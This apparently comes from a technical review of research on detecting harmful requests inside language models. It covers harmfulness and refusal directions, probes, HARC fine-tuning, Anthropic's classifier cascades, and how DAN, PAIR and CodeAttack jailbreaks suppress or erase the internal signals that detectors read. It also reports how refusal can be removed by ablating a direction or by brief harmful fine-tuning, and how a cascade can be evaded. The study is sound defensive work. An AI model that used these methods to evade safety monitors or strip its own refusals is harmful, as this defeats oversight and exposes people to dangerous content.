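The model's hidden states group by harmfulness at the request's last token and by whether the model is about to refuse at the prompt's last token. The LessWrong post on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also checks neighbouring positions, averaging over the middle layers. Only at the request's last token did both the harmful requests that were accepted and the harmless requests that were refused fall on the correct side for harmfulness in every model.

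The result at the request's last token is some evidence that the model's state there reflects more than alarming words. Models often refuse harmless requests because they sound dangerous, and if the state reflected only the wording, those requests would probably cluster with the harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the result at the prompt's last token. If the model misjudges a harmful request as harmless and therefore answers it, its state there would fall in the harmless cluster even if the clusters represented harm. Clustering can't rule this out, so they turned to interventions.

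### Adding a direction to the model's states

Both interventions use a difference of means. At a given layer and token position, the direction is

v = (average harmful state − average harmless state) / length of that difference

Dividing by the length gives a vector of length 1. The vector v is the harmfulness direction when computed at the request's last token and the refusal direction when computed at the prompt's last token. Arditi and colleagues introduced the refusal direction in 2024. Removing it makes models refuse less. In a replication reported in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing it lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 68% to 20%.

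Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-2, which makes them nearly orthogonal. This is weak evidence that the model represents harmfulness and refusal as separate concepts, because both directions can be computed from the same two sets of prompts by changing only the token position. A model that represented a single concept, harm, differently at the two positions could also produce a low cosine.

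Steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the model's states as it runs, also doesn't immediately distinguish the two directions, because adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests. A model could refuse because it now treats the request as harmful, or because the added direction makes the words of a refusal more likely.

### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which these two explanations predict different answers. After a request, they ask whether it could cause harm, and the model should answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. "No" normally resembles a refusal, but here it means that the request is harmless. Their slides illustrate the results with requests about making a cake and making a bomb.

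| Request | Without steering | Steered with the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction makes the model classify the cake request as harmful, and reversing it makes the model classify the bomb request as harmless. The refusal direction makes the model answer "No" in both cases. If the refusal direction had made the requests seem more harmful, the answer for the cake should have moved towards "Certainly" and the answer for the bomb should have stayed there. The two directions therefore affect the model's output differently, which a low cosine similarity between them could not establish.

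The task gives less support to the further claim that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgment of harm. A direction that strongly promotes "No" would hide any change in judgment, since the model already answered "No" for the cake. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would make a change easier to detect.

A reader commenting on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. Zhao's team replied that "refusal direction" is a functional name, and that the direction probably works by drawing out words that mean refusal. If so, it is closer to a push towards certain words than to a considered decision. Without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", the team would expect a mixture of responses, with the model sometimes ignoring the question and declining.

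### Latent Guard and what survives fine-tuning

If harmfulness can be read from a model's internal state even when the model fails to refuse, a detector can use that state to flag harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues propose such a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether its state is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B on requests that had jailbroken a model through adversarial suffixes (strings of text appended to defeat refusal), persuasion or prompt templates, and on the two groups from the clustering test that the model had handled wrongly.

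Latent Guard's clearest advantage was on persuasion prompts. On Qwen2, it classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. It also did particularly well on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused. Zhao and colleagues call it competitive overall and better only "in some cases", so the persuasion result is not representative of the whole comparison.

The persuasion prompts are all harmful, so the 75% is the share that Latent Guard caught at one detector setting. Interpreting it also requires knowing the share of harmless requests that the same setting flags. The prompts had already succeeded against the model whose states Latent Guard reads, which probably makes the test harder for Latent Guard than for Llama Guard, a separate model that the attacks weren't chosen to defeat.

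Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. This reversed the models' refusals but barely changed the harmfulness signal at the request's last token. An attacker who also trained the model to make its internal states for harmful and harmless requests look alike would be a different and harder case. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that benign fine-tuning weakened refusals and the signal at the prompt's last token, but they could still read harm at the request's last token. If refusal can fail while the representation of harm stays intact, freezing the layers that represent harm may not be enough to protect refusal.

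### How different jailbreaks affect the two signals

Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks moved the state at the prompt's last token towards acceptance, while the state at the request's last token still looked like that of a harmful request. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined three kinds of attack in more detail. They computed the harmfulness and refusal directions from 300 AdvBench prompts and 300 harmless UltraChat prompts, then measured how far successful jailbreaks moved the states along each direction.

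- DAN asks the model to play a persona without restrictions. It left the harmfulness signal in place and suppressed refusal, much as Zhao and colleagues' account predicts.
- PAIR uses another language model to rewrite a request until it works. On Llama-3.1-8B, it pushed the harmfulness signal below that of harmless prompts in nearly every layer, yet refusal stayed active.
- CodeAttack disguises a request as a programming task. Both signals were close to those of harmless prompts.

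This seriously limits a detector like Latent Guard. It would have a good chance of catching DAN, but PAIR and CodeAttack both remove the signal it relies on. The PAIR results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the refusal direction determines whether the model refuses, because the attacks succeeded while that direction was active. Either the direction captures only part of what controls refusal, or the model did not act on it.

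Some of the missing signal returns once the model starts to reply. Chua and colleagues averaged the states over the first 32 tokens of the reply and computed a new harmfulness direction from harmful and harmless replies. On this measure, replies to DAN and PAIR resembled other harmful replies. Replies to CodeAttack gave a weaker signal, but it was still distinct from that of harmless replies. A detector that reads the reply could therefore catch requests that a prompt-only detector would miss, but only after the harmful text has begun.

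### Training the two signals to rise together

HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is a fine-tuning method meant to close the gap between recognising harm and refusing. For a harmful prompt, it adds the penalty

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm is the cosine between the state at the request's last token and the harmfulness direction, p_ref is the cosine between the state at the prompt's last token and the refusal direction, and m is a target of 0.5. A jailbreak with p_harm at 0.6 and p_ref at 0.1 has a penalty of 0.4, all from the low p_ref. For harmless prompts, the penalty applies whenever either cosine is above zero. HARC uses similar penalties on the reply. It also trains the model to refuse and discourages changes to the model's output on harmless prompts.

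The formula pushes both signals up on the same prompts, but no term directly links the two. Chua and colleagues recomputed the directions every 200 steps as the model changed. After training, the two directions had a higher cosine similarity in the trained layers (25 to 28 of Llama's 32) and in the layers after them.

The table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Attack success is the average over four attacks: PAIR, CodeAttack, one based on persuasion and one based on nested fiction.

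| Model | Training | Average attack success | CodeAttack success | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 6.7% | 15.7% | 48.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
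| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 32.4% | 39.7% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

HARC's main strength is that it blocks most attacks without making the model refuse many harmless requests. DPO blocked more attacks on Llama but made the model refuse almost half of the safe questions. HARC still had difficulty with CodeAttack, as expected, because it strengthens existing signals and CodeAttack leaves very little to strengthen.

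These results support the idea that the two signals matter for refusal, but they don't isolate the effect of coupling them. Ordinary fine-tuning used the same prompts but lacked HARC's term for preserving harmless behaviour, which could account for much of the difference in false refusals. Someone with access to the weights can also undo the protection with about 160 harmful examples. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the change, which also helps the model keep its other abilities.

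### How separate the two signals are

How far the harmfulness and refusal directions separate depends on the layer and the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the two directions were most alike around layer 12 and furthest apart from about layer 20 to layer 28. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between them stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network and rose sharply at the end. Across five model families, the separation at the prompt was clearest in Llama and Gemma and weaker in Mistral and Qwen. Zhao and colleagues' contrast between two tokens may therefore be much less useful at some layers, possibly including Llama's middle layers, where many probes do well.

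Comparing two directions at the same token rules out position as the cause of a low cosine. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares the refusal direction with the direction for moral judgment (whether the model is about to approve or disapprove) at the template token where the model commits to a reply. The cosine was 0.10 in OLMo-3-7B, 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B. The states at this token vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, so unrelated directions can easily have a cosine of 0.4. The OLMo and Llama figures are well below that, but Qwen's is close enough to leave open whether its two directions are related.

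The same work on OLMo-3 suggests that refusal still depends on harm. Reblitz-Richardson moved parts of the moral representation from one request to a matched one and measured how much moral judgment and refusal each shifted. Transferring more of the representation kept increasing the effect on moral judgment, but the effect on refusal levelled off at that of transferring a single harm direction. Refusal in OLMo-3 appears to use a narrow harm signal and little of the wider moral content, whereas refusal in Llama used more of that content.

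The two also seem to have different origins. The direction that separates refused from accepted requests in the finished OLMo-3 has a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its counterpart in the base model, whereas the moral representation was almost fully formed by the end of pretraining. In the same model family, *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* reports that harmfulness directions from late pretraining steered the finished model modestly, and those from after post-training worked much better. These results are consistent with pretraining producing a representation of harm and later training connecting it to refusal.

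Whether refusal has a single direction is less certain. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, looked for one while holding harm fixed and found none in small Qwen models, although a full linear probe could still predict fairly well whether the model would refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that directions for different kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety and refusing for lack of ability, have different effects at moderate steering strengths and look nearly identical only when the steering is strong. A probe trained on "refusal" may therefore combine several distinct signals.

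Zhao and colleagues' clustering result also has a possible counterexample. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* plots states at layer 12, where wrongly refused harmless requests overlap with requests that the model accepted. If refusal organised the states at this layer, the wrongly refused requests should be nearer to the other refused requests. However, the paper plots this layer because different tasks separate best there, and the plot reduces thousands of dimensions to a few, so it may not show a refusal signal that is present.

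### Choosing a token for a probe

A probe trained at the prompt's last token can learn refusal even if its training labels are all about harm. An aligned model refuses nearly all AdvBench prompts and answers nearly all Alpaca prompts, so harmfulness and refusal both fit the labels. Testing on held-out prompts from the same datasets won't show which one the probe learned. A probe that has learned refusal misses harmful requests that the model is about to answer, where a separate detector is most needed, and wrongly flags harmless requests that the model is about to refuse.

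Refusal can't be the only thing readable at the prompt's last token, because Zhou and colleagues separated the same kinds of prompts almost as well in base models, which have had no refusal training. The classification instruction that David and Fomin add may help for a related reason. With it, the model is about to produce a verdict at the end of the prompt instead of a reply.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) studies attacks spread over several turns. It also found that, in most settings, directions from the request's last token separated harmful cases better than directions from the end of the template.

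Probing the request's last token has a weakness, because the user chooses that token, whereas the template's closing tokens are always the same. If the harmful and harmless training prompts differ in their final punctuation, as AdvBench and Alpaca do, the probe can tell them apart by punctuation alone. An attacker can also change the last token by appending text to the request. Averaging over all the request's tokens would make the detector less dependent on any one token, though it could dilute a signal that is strongest at the end.

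A developer can test whether a probe has learned refusal instead of harmfulness by scoring it only on harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. A probe that has learned refusal will rank the harmless requests as more harmful, giving an AUROC below 0.5, even if its AUROC on the usual test set is close to 1.

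## Anthropic's test of probes, retrained final layers and fully trained classifiers

Most of the detectors described so far read a model's states without changing its layers. Only a comparison on the same data can show whether retraining some or all of the layers improves harm detection enough to justify the extra compute. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct comparison in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They built linear probes, classifiers with only the last layers retrained, and fully trained classifiers from a single family of Anthropic's models, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained all of them on the same prompts about biological weapons and evaluated them on the same test.

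*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic guards a model with separate language models trained as classifiers. The guarded model refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers, but running it took 23.7% more compute. To reduce this extra compute, Cunningham and colleagues focused on classifying prompts, which contain the vast majority of the tokens that a deployed model processes. A prompt classifier also processes exactly the same text as the main model, so the two can share computation.

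### Training data and test prompts

The training set had about 70,000 prompts, half of which sought information about building biological weapons and half of which were harmless. Claude 3.5 models wrote all of them, following a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The team then transformed the prompts, for example by putting a request into a jailbreak template, translating it, encoding it in a cipher or adding the first words of a compliant reply. Attempts to teach the model a new cipher also counted as harmful. Each classifier saw every prompt once, in about 2,200 batches of 32.

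The same models wrote both halves, so a classifier could not succeed in training by recognising a prompt's source, a shortcut available to the classifiers of Zhou and colleagues. Topic should also have been a poor guide, because harmless prompts can come close to the forbidden subject. Sharma and colleagues' example constitution for chemical weapons permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but not purifying restricted ones.

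The team made about 4,000 of the harmful test prompts by altering a fixed set of dangerous biology questions, using some transformations from the training set and some new ones. The other 2,500 came from the red-teaming of Sharma and colleagues' system, in which outsiders tried to break its defences for bounties of up to $15,000. The team kept inputs that had drawn a harmful reply, as judged by a classifier that reads replies. The harmless test prompts included many hard negatives from OR-Bench, so the false positive rates in this test should be well above those in ordinary traffic.

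For comparison, the team fully trained classifiers of five sizes. The largest, XL, is a copy of the main model and takes as much compute to run. L, M, S and XS take about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much.

### Mean, moving-average and suffix probes

A prompt has one state per token at each layer, and a probe has to turn these into a single score. Cunningham and colleagues tried three ways to do this. In the formulas below, which omit the offset b, h_t is the state of token t at the chosen layer, T is the number of tokens and w is the probe's vector of weights.

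The mean probe averages the states over the whole prompt and scores the average:

p = sigmoid(w·(h_1 + h_2 + … + h_T) / T)

Averaging works badly when a short harmful passage sits in a long harmless text. If w·h is −2 for 980 tokens of a 1,000-token prompt and +4 for the 20 harmful ones, the average is −1.88, which the sigmoid converts to 0.13. A harmless prompt with w·h at −2 for every token would get 0.12.

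The moving-average probe uses the same w but scores each token separately and keeps a running average:

s_t = sigmoid(w·h_t)

e_t = 0.5·s_t + 0.5·e_(t−1), starting from e_0 = 0

The prompt's score is the highest value e_t reaches. In the example, e_t stays near 0.12 until the harmful passage begins, rises to 0.55 after one harmful token and passes 0.92 after four. The length of the surrounding text does not affect this peak.

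The drawback is that a factor of 0.5 smooths very little, since the latest four tokens carry 94% of the weight. One harmless token that happens to score highly can lift the running average above one half, and this is more likely in a long prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) later trained probes on short prompts about cyberattacks and tested them on very long ones. The moving-average probe missed only 1.7% of the long attacks, compared with 99% for the mean probe, but it flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% for the mean probe.

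The suffix probe adds a text to the end of the prompt and reads only the last token of that text:

p = sigmoid(w·h_T), where T is now the last token of the suffix

The suffix contains a question about whether the dialogue includes information that enables biological harm, a warning that such content may be hidden in fiction or code words, and an instruction not to be overzealous. It ends with the unfinished answer "The dialog was". The probe therefore reads a token at which the model is about to give a verdict, as with David and Fomin's classification instruction. Unlike the other two probes, the suffix probe requires the main model to process extra tokens that it doesn't need for its reply.

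### Retraining the last layers on a branch

In early experiments, the team found that linear probes performed well all the way up to the model's final layer. If the late states already contain a readable judgment of harm, building a classifier may require retraining very little of the network above them, so the team started by retraining the final layers.

If only the last layer of a 32-layer model is retrained, the classifier and the main model share layers 1 to 31, and the prompt passes through them once. The original layer 32 then uses the resulting states to produce the reply, while the retrained copy uses them to produce a verdict. The classifier also processes the suffix from the suffix probe, which the copy learns to complete with "harmful" or "not". The suffix comes after the prompt, and tokens cannot attend to later ones, so adding it cannot change the states that the main model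 needs for its reply.

The main model's weights don't change, so it loses none of its abilities, and its replies stay the same unless the classifier blocks them. Training the main model to classify requests would remove the need for the extra layer, but Cunningham and colleagues list several reasons against it. The training could harm the model's other abilities, fixing a weakness in the safeguard would mean changing the model that customers use, and the main model's training is already complicated. A separate, fully trained classifier also leaves the main model unchanged, but it doesn't reuse any of the main model's computation.

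DeepMind had earlier used this kind of branching to train Sparrow, a dialogue agent. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes how the developers froze the bottom 64 layers of an 80-layer model and fine-tuned the top 16 to make scoring models, one of which estimated the chance that Sparrow had broken a rule in a conversation. The developers shared the frozen layers so that they could hold five models in memory at once during training. They did not compare the result with full fine-tuning.

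Cunningham and colleagues compared versions in which they retrained the last 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers. They set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, in inverse proportion to the number of layers retrained, so training the last tenth of the model would use ten times the usual rate. Preliminary runs on smaller datasets had shown that the best rate depended strongly on the number of layers, and that a poorly chosen rate did less damage when batches were small. With a fixed learning rate, differences between the versions could easily have reflected how well that rate suited each one, rather than the effect of retraining more layers.

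### Log-space AUROC

Ordinary AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of harmful prompts caught against the false positive rate. Rates between 0.1% and 1%, where a detector may have to operate, make up only 0.9% of the horizontal axis. Log-space AUROC measures the area with that axis on a logarithmic scale, so the step from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the step from 1% to 10%. Cunningham and colleagues used only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%.

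Drug researchers use the same measure over the same range, because they can afford to test only the few molecules that a model ranks highest. In the form given in *Advancements in Ligand-Based Virtual Screening*, it is

log-space AUROC = ½ ∫ TPR(10^u) du, for u from −3 to −1

TPR is the true positive rate (the share of harmful examples caught) at a false positive rate of 10^u. The factor of ½ divides by the width of the range, so a perfect detector scores 1. Random guessing scores about 0.02, compared with 0.5 on ordinary AUROC.

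Two invented detectors show how the choice of measure can reverse a ranking.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught at false positive rates of 0.1% to 1% | 50% | 80% |
| Caught at 1% to 10% | 95% | 80% |
| Caught above 10% | 97% | 97% |
| Ordinary AUROC | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Log-space AUROC | 0.73 | 0.80 |

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) found that probes on Llama-3.3-70B had about the same AUROC as fully fine-tuned classifiers with 8 to 12 billion parameters. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model classifier caught 55%.

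Log-space AUROC still gives half its weight to false-positive rates between 1% and 10%, which are far too high for a detector that blocks users directly. For comparison, Sharma and colleagues' classifiers raised refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The weighting matters less in this test because the deliberately difficult harmless prompts raise all the false-positive rates, and because a higher rate is acceptable for a detector that only selects prompts for closer inspection.

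### Performance and cost

The table lists the detectors roughly from best to worst. Anthropic does not disclose the architecture of its models, so the team chose illustrative figures, rather than measurements, for the compute used by the mean probe, the moving-average probe and the retrained layer.

| Detector | Added compute, as a share of the main model's | Log-space AUROC relative to the others |
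|---|---|---|
| XL, fully trained | 100% | Highest |
| XL, last layer retrained | 4.25% | Close to XL, about level with L |
| L, fully trained | 25% | About level with one retrained layer |
| M, fully trained | 9% | Above all the probes |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between S and M |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between S and M |
| S, fully trained | 2% | Just below the two better probes |
| XS, fully trained | 0.6% | Above the mean probe |
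| Mean probe | 0.1% | Lowest |

A detector made by retraining one layer therefore performed about as well as a separate classifier that uses 25% as much compute as the main model, while using perhaps a sixth of that classifier's compute. The post's opening summary says that such detectors "outperform" the separate classifier, but the results section describes the two as performing at a similar level. The second description is safer because the team had few training runs.

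The suffix probe and the retrained layer are particularly useful to compare because both rely on the same suffix. Moving from the probe to the retrained layer adds 1.25 percentage points to the illustrative compute overhead and raises performance from somewhere between S and M to about the level of L. The late states therefore held information about harm that a weighted sum of one token's state did not extract. The retrained layer can draw on the other tokens and has far more weights to fit, and the experiment does not separate these two advantages. A small non-linear probe on the same suffix token would help separate them, because it would have more weights but still no access to the other tokens.

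The suffix itself seems to have helped little, since the moving-average probe did about as well without it, using a thirtieth of the compute in the illustrative estimate. A suffix also delays the main model's reply, because the main model has to process it before the detector can classify the exchange. A small separate classifier can run in parallel without delaying the reply.

Retraining more than one layer showed no clear benefit. Scores for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers followed no trend, and any gain was smaller than the variation between runs. The fully trained XL classifier scored slightly higher than all of them. If each additional layer added the same 1.25 points of compute, retraining 16 would bring the total to 23%, nearly as much as running the L classifier.

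In an experiment on a small open model, retraining also helped and going deeper added little. Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, added a branch to Qwen3-0.6B halfway up its 28 layers, leaving the main model's output unchanged. In the branch, they fitted low-rank adapters, which are small trainable corrections to frozen weights, to the feed-forward part of each remaining layer. They also trained a non-linear probe on the frozen states of three layers, using the same data. They compared the branch and the probe by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct.

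| Detector on Qwen3-0.6B | F1 on prompts | F1 on replies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on frozen layers | 81.3 | 72.5 |
| Branch with adapters | 86.7 | 81.5 |

Because this probe was non-linear, the limits of linear probes cannot fully explain the gain on the branch. In a separate test on replies read token by token, with a false alarm rate of 5%, adapting 14 layers caught 83.5% of the harmful replies and adapting all 28 caught 84.5%. The deeper version needed about twice as much additional compute. These results cover harmful content in general, so they usefully complement a test on biological weapons alone. But the model is tiny by current standards, and adapters on all 28 layers change the weights in a much more restricted way than full fine-tuning does.

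A fine-tuned classifier also beat probes in the matched comparison in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026). The classifier, built on a 7-billion-parameter model, had an AUROC of 0.995, against 0.982 for the best probe on a 32-billion-parameter model. The size of classifier that a probe can match probably depends on the task and the measure. On Claude, the better probes matched classifiers that used between 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model. On ordinary AUROC, McKenzie and colleagues' probes matched classifiers that were 11% to 17% of the main model's size.

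### Worse loss, equal test scores

The partially retrained classifiers had much higher losses on prompts like their training data than fully trained classifiers with equal test scores. Loss is higher when a classifier gives less probability to the correct answer. Cunningham and colleagues recorded each classifier's loss over the last 100 batches of training, or about 3,200 prompts. Each prompt came up only once, so the classifier had not trained on these prompts before scoring them, and the result works as a validation loss. The partially retrained classifiers' losses were similar to those of much smaller classifiers, which did far worse on the test.

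Anyone choosing between detectors by validation loss would therefore have picked the wrong one, because a small, fully trained classifier looked as good as the retrained layer by that measure but let through many more jailbreaks.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the size of the underlying model explains the result. A partially retrained classifier uses the states of the XL model, which has learned more from pretraining than the smaller models. This should help most with unfamiliar prompts, such as new transformations and attacks written by people, and much less with prompts that resemble the training data.

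That explanation is plausible, but freezing most of the network may also have helped, by preventing the classifier from fitting peculiarities of the training set. The fully trained XL classifier starts from the same large model, and its clear advantage in loss over the partially retrained versions shrinks to a slight one on the test. Much of what the classifier learned about the synthetic prompts in full training evidently did not carry over to other prompts, and the theory of feature distortion gives a reason to expect this. Retraining the last layer of the L model would help to separate the two explanations, but the team branched only from XL. If the retrained L classifier also did better on the test than its loss suggested, the size of the XL model could not be the whole explanation.

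The puzzle could also come partly from comparing two different measures. Loss depends on a classifier's confidence, while log-space AUROC depends only on how it ranks the prompts. A classifier that gives every harmful prompt a probability of 0.7 and every harmless one 0.3 ranks them perfectly, with a loss of 0.36. One that gives 0.99 and 0.01 ranks them just as well, with a loss of 0.01. If the partially retrained classifiers were merely less confident, their high loss would be weak evidence of how well they tell the prompts apart. Scoring the last 100 batches by log-space AUROC would show whether this happened.

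### The cost of a cascade

A developer doesn't have to choose a single detector. In the cascade that the team tested, a cheap first stage scores every prompt and treats those below a threshold as harmless. It forwards the rest to the fully trained XL classifier, which makes the final decision. The cost is

C = C₁ + f·C₂

C₁ and C₂ are the amounts of compute the two stages use per prompt, and f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage forwards. The formula leaves out harmful prompts because they make up a negligible share of real traffic. If a moving-average probe uses 0.1% of the main model's compute, the second stage uses 100%, and the probe forwards 5% of harmless traffic, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1%. The second stage accounts for nearly all of this, so reducing the probe's compute further would save almost nothing, while halving f would nearly halve the total.

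We can check the formula against Anthropic's later system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a version whose first stage used about a third as much compute per input as the second and forwarded about 10% of traffic. The formula gives a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, the same share that the developers report.

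Rearranging the formula gives the amount of traffic each first stage can forward within a fixed compute budget. The figures below are calculated from the compute requirements given earlier.

| First stage | Its own cost | Can forward within a 5% budget | Within a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | 4.9% | 9.9% |
| XS classifier | 0.6% | 4.4% | 9.4% |
| S classifier | 2% | 3.0% | 8.0% |
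| Suffix probe | 3% | 2.0% | 7.0% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | 0.75% | 5.75% |
| M classifier | 9% | Over budget | 1.0% |

When total compute was below 5%, the moving-average probe was the best first stage, since a retrained layer leaves almost no compute for the second stage. Above that, the retrained layer generally did better because it ranks prompts more accurately. Using either as a first stage reduced the compute needed for the XL classifier more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance, and both beat the small separate classifiers as first stages across the range of compute levels. The 5% threshold depends on illustrative compute figures, however. If a retrained layer actually uses 2% rather than 4.25%, it would become competitive at a lower total.

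Some cascades did slightly better than the XL classifier alone, though they never averaged the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the two stages making different mistakes. For example, the XL classifier might flag 95% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones, while the first stage forwards 99% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones. If their mistakes were unrelated, the cascade would flag 94% of harmful prompts (0.95 × 0.99) but only 0.05% of harmless ones (0.01 × 0.05). In practice, the XL classifier is more likely to flag a harmless prompt if the first stage forwards it, so the real gain is much smaller.

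The main danger of a cascade is that the second stage receives only the prompts that the first stage forwards, so it cannot catch a harmful prompt that the first stage has dismissed. An attacker who finds a wording that reliably keeps the probe's score low also gets past the stronger classifier. A fixed set of test prompts hardly reveals this weakness, because nobody wrote those prompts to evade the probe.

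### Attacks, repeated runs and untried layers

No one attacked these detectors directly, and Cunningham and colleagues say that this kind of testing is needed before anyone relies on them. The red-teamers whose prompts the study used were attacking Claude 3.5 models and did not know about the probes or the retrained layers. A probe could be easier to attack than a separate classifier because it reads the internal states of the model under attack, and a prompt that disrupts the model's usual processing may also disturb those states.

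The choice of red-team prompts may also have favoured the probes. Sharma and colleagues' system used fully trained classifiers, which had learned from a later version of the same synthetic data. Prompts that got a harmful reply out of that system could exploit weaknesses that the fully trained classifiers in this comparison share, but attackers had never targeted the probes. A fairer test would give attackers equal time against each kind of detector.

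The smaller classifiers may be capable of better results than their ranking here, because the team pretrained each one on an amount of data in proportion to its size. A developer planning to run a small classifier on all traffic could justify pretraining it for much longer, or training it to imitate a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues accept that this might make small models the better choice.

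The scores for trained classifiers average three runs, which differed only in the order of the training prompts. Three runs are enough to distinguish one retrained layer from the S classifier, but probably not to distinguish it from the L classifier or to detect a modest benefit from retraining 16 layers instead of one. All the runs concern biological weapons, a narrow subject with a distinctive vocabulary, and the suffix names that subject explicitly. A detector for every kind of harm would have to learn a less clearly defined category and might gain more from retraining additional layers.

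Every partially retrained version kept the bottom of the network fixed and changed the top, so the experiment provides no evidence about retraining early or middle layers alone. In image recognition, the choice of layers can matter a good deal. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) adapted trained networks to new conditions by retraining one part at a time on small sets of labelled images. Retraining the first layers worked best for corrupted images, the middle layers for new subtypes of familiar categories, and the last layer when the relation between features and labels had changed. On tissue images from different hospitals, retraining only the embedding layer, which is the first, gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for the whole network and 87.5% for the last three layers. On satellite images, retraining the last three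 layers worked best.

Ciphers and unfamiliar languages change the surface of a request but not its meaning, somewhat as corruption does to an image, so retraining early layers might be a good way to adapt a detector to them. The analogy is loose, however. In Lee and colleagues' work, the advantage of retraining only the first layers shrank as training data grew, and Cunningham and colleagues had 70,000 prompts, many already in ciphers and other languages.

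They also had a practical reason to retrain layers near the top of the network. A branch saves compute only on the layers below the first one it changes. Retraining layer 3 of a 32-layer model would change the input to every later layer, so the classifier would have to run 30 of the 32 layers a second time, using 94% of the compute of a full copy.

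## Why training more layers can lose useful features

Anthropic's fully trained classifier clearly outperformed the partially retrained ones on prompts like its training data, but only slightly outperformed them on held-out attacks. Earlier work on image recognition found a more extreme version of this pattern, in which full training did better on familiar data but worse on unfamiliar data. The usual explanation is that training changes a network's features mainly for the kinds of input in the training set, while the output layer changes for every input.

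### Probing and full fine-tuning on unfamiliar images

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared two ways to train classifiers from pretrained image networks. They either froze the network and fitted a linear probe to its last features, or added a new output layer and trained all the weights. They then tested each classifier on new images of the familiar kind and on images that differed systematically. In one case, they trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. In another, the training images for "bear" showed black bears and sloth bears, while the test images showed brown bears and polar bears. In a third, they trained on satellite images from North America and tested on satellite images from Africa and Europe. They tested ten such shifts in all, and did not use the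 shifted images for training or for choosing the settings.

| Method | Average accuracy on familiar images | Average accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probe first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The two exceptions were collections that other researchers had built to resemble the training images as closely as possible. The sketch dataset widens the average gap considerably, because full fine-tuning reached only 55.5% there and probing reached 79.7%. Without that dataset, probing still leads by 5 points on average, down from about 7.

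Kumar and colleagues propose the remedy in the last row of the table. They fit the probe with the network frozen, use the probe's weights as the starting output layer, and then train all the layers. This takes about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning because fitting the probe adds very little.

### The mechanism in a two-layer model

To explain the result, Kumar and colleagues analysed a much simpler network:

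f(x) = v·Bx

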